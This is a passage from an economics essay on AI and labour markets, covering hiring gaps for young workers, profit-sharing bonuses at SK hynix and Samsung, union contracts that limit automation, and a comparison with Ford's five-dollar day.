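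The gap has grown from 15 per cent in July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more young people left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 per cent.

Base pay hardly changed, but employers may still have wanted fewer young workers. In a competitive market, graduates can take other work if software firms will only hire them for less, and young people's employment did grow in the less exposed occupations. Employers may also avoid cutting starting salaries because they expect worse work in return, as efficiency-wage theory suggests, and instead hire fewer people at the usual rate. If employers now take only the strongest applicants, average pay could also hold steady while the amount a given person can earn falls.

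Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that these figures show AI caused the gap. Several findings suggest that it played a part. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, and are absent where they mainly use it to help with the work. The gap remains when technology firms are excluded, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks once the researchers allow for differences in education between occupations, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP records do.

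The Danish data allow a more direct test, because they show which workplaces had adopted chatbots. Young workers' share of jobs in the exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8 per cent. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that even the largest effect consistent with their data would explain only 0.14 points of the fall, less than a quarter.

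This counts against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring graduates. It does not rule out that firms stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, since firms that had not yet adopted chatbots could have expected that too. The Danish records also end in 2024, and much of the American gap may have opened after that.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a wider measure from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that employers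 would have added at the earlier pace but did not.

The report only suggests AI as a cause. Its researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Measuring from April 2023 makes the fall in white-collar jobs look larger because firms had recently hired so many people. The fall does not contradict the growth in the ADP records, which cover only firms that stayed in the data throughout. Such firms tend to grow faster than the economy as a whole.

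Neither bargaining nor rent-sharing helps a person whom nobody hires, because she cannot ask for a raise or join a strike. Fewer openings also make it riskier for people with jobs to quit. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, who wants governments to spend part of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. His reason is that "tighter job markets give workers options", so his proposal applies the competitive explanation of wages.

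### Bidding for a few researchers

AI companies have competed fiercely for a small group of workers. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had reason to exaggerate a rival's offers, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the company had made such offers only for a small number of senior roles.

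Several rich companies wanted the same researchers at the same time, and even much smaller offers would be hard to explain without that competition. The researchers had not organised, no law required companies to pay them more, and no public campaign called for it. One person who finds a better way to train a model can improve a product with hundreds of millions of users and save a great deal on computing, so a leading researcher's marginal product may be enormous.

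Other workers, such as accountants, gained little from the competition for leading AI researchers because they could not do the researchers' jobs. After the pandemic, by contrast, an American cook could become a warehouse worker within days, so higher offers in one industry raised pay in others.

Denmark offers a more ordinary example of workers gaining by moving. By December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than similar non-users to have changed occupation, often to become IT support specialists or office clerks. The earnings of the users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do work they lacked experience in. But people often change occupation for better pay, and the 12-point gap compares these users with all other workers rather than with non-users who also changed occupation. Moves to better-paid occupations account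 for only about 3 of the 12 points.

### Sharing the profits from memory chips

The largest known payments to ordinary employees have come from two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics. Both make the memory chips that AI data centres need, and their profits have risen sharply with demand. *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026. That is about 7 billion won for each of its roughly 35,000 employees.

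Under an agreement with its unions, SK hynix puts 10 per cent of operating profit into a bonus pool. For 2026 that would be 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (roughly half a million US dollars) per employee. This year's dispute was over how to pay the bonus. In August negotiators agreed on 60 per cent in company shares and 40 per cent in cash, but the production workers' unions rejected the deal. In September the unions accepted an even split, with only 57 per cent of voters in favour (Nam (2026), *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). The year's bargaining ended without a strike.

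Samsung came much closer to one. Its largest union had announced a general strike for 21 May 2026, and the two sides settled the night before. 박 (2026) gives the terms in *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효"*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24. Samsung will put 10.5 per cent of the chip division's results, on a measure agreed with the unions, into a bonus pool. It will pay the bonuses in shares, with no cap, and the scheme runs until 2035 if certain conditions are met. Some employees stood to receive about US$400,000, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars.

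The timing suggests that the strike threat mattered. In April the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, told members that an 18-day strike would cost Samsung 18 trillion won in operating profit. In October he denied to a parliamentary committee that the union had bargained on the basis of a strike (권 2026, *최승호 삼성 노조위원장 "파업 전제로 교섭 진행했던 건 아냐"*). He pointed to five or six months of legal negotiations and an 80 per cent vote in favour. The negotiations may well have been orderly, but Samsung's managers still had to consider what would happen on 21 May if they refused.

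The deal costs Samsung a tenth of its yearly profit, which it earns in about 37 days. If a strike stopped all profit, as Choi's figure implies, Samsung would have had to expect five or six weeks of strikes a year for the deal to pay for itself. The same calculation for Ford gave 150 working days out of 300. Fear of a strike is therefore a much more plausible reason for the Korean bonuses than for the five-dollar day. It still doesn't fully explain them, because some chip production would probably continue during a strike and Samsung has promised to pay for ten years.

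### Did rival employers matter too?

SK hynix and Samsung also compete for staff. SK hynix adopted its 10 per cent share in 2025, so by spring 2026 Samsung's chip engineers could see what they might earn for the same work at SK hynix. Samsung's 10.5 per cent looks a lot like an attempt to match it.

The distribution of the money is consistent with competition for workers. Samsung gave employees in its phone, television and appliance division shares worth only 6 million won, about a hundredth of the largest bonuses in its chip division. SK hynix, a rival chipmaker, had no reason to poach them. But these employees also could not have stopped chip production, so a company responding only to the threat of a strike might have divided the money the same way.

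Production workers are a better test of whether competition or bargaining raised pay, because an employer worried about losing engineers could have paid them more without raising anyone else's pay, as the American firms with valuable patents mostly did. SK hynix's production workers bargained over the same bonus scheme through their own unions, and at Samsung the agreement covered memory staff as a group. Competition probably set a standard for what chip workers could ask for, and collective bargaining spread it to people whom rivals were less eager to hire. Records of how many people moved between the companies, and at what pay, would help to separate the effects of competition and bargaining.

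The unequal bonuses have divided Samsung's workers. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports a sharp drop in the largest union's membership. In December another union voted to reject the chip bonus and reopen negotiations, although its representatives had signed the deal. It wants one standard for every division, but Samsung refused. Device staff could argue that they had helped support the chip business in 2023, when it lost about 15 trillion won but still raised wages by 4 per cent.

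Other unions have copied the demand for a share of profits. The Straits Times describes disputes in the car and heavy industries, where workers also want protection against losing their jobs to AI. But the labour ministry has issued guidance that unions may not strike over bonuses set as a fixed percentage of profit. If the guidance holds, it will weaken the strike threat that seems to have produced the Samsung deal. Social pressure acting through the law can also favour owners, as it did when Parliament banned combinations of workmen in Adam Smith's time.

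### Contracts that limit automation

The Korean deals share profits with workers but do not stop the companies from replacing them. Some American unions have bargained directly over replacement. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract under which Hollywood studios could not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or use it to reduce a writer's credit. Studios also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they were given was AI-generated. The contract still let studios use AI, but it made replacing part of a writer's work with AI less profitable.

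Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts had a stronger position, because their strikes close ports that much of the economy relies on. They went on strike for three days in October 2024. Their new contract, ratified in February 2025, raises basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can still introduce partly automated machinery on terms meant to protect existing jobs.

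A simple wage agreement gives an employer more reason to automate. Both contracts address this problem, but they cannot protect people they don't cover. A studio in another country can use AI as it likes, and cargo can move to a more automated port.

### How these cases compare with Ford

None of the groups that have gained from AI so far was in quite the same position as Ford's men in 1914.

| | Rents available | Ease of replacing the workers | Ability to stop production | Rival employers | Result |
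|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1914 | Very large | Easy | High, especially by slowing down together | Many, at about half the new pay | Minimum pay doubled |
| Leading AI researchers | Large expected future profits | Very hard | Individual departures can delay projects | A few rich companies bidding at once | Very high offers to a small number |
| Korean memory-chip staff | Very large | Harder for engineers than for production workers | High if most workers strike | Each company is the other's main rival | About a tenth of profits |
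| Danish chatbot users | Small or uncertain | Varies by occupation | Little used | Many, but none visibly paying for chatbot skills | No detectable change in pay |
| Young Americans seeking exposed jobs | Varies by employer | Easy, and AI may do some of the work | None before they are hired | Fewer openings | Fewer jobs at about the same base pay |

SK hynix earns far larger rents per worker than Ford did, but its workers get a smaller share of them. Ford budgeted half of its forecast profit for the five-dollar day, while SK hynix shares a tenth of its profit. A company can make its employees rich with a small part of a very large profit, so the size of a bonus is weak evidence of how much power employees have.

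The Korean payments also depend on profits staying high. Samsung paid its chip staff no performance bonus for 2023, when the division made a loss. Ford's men, by contrast, received the same five dollars a day in good years and bad for as long as the company kept the rate. The Korean deals leave out the suppliers' employees who help make the chips. Choi told the parliamentary committee that the union would consider these workers' contribution in the 2027 negotiations.
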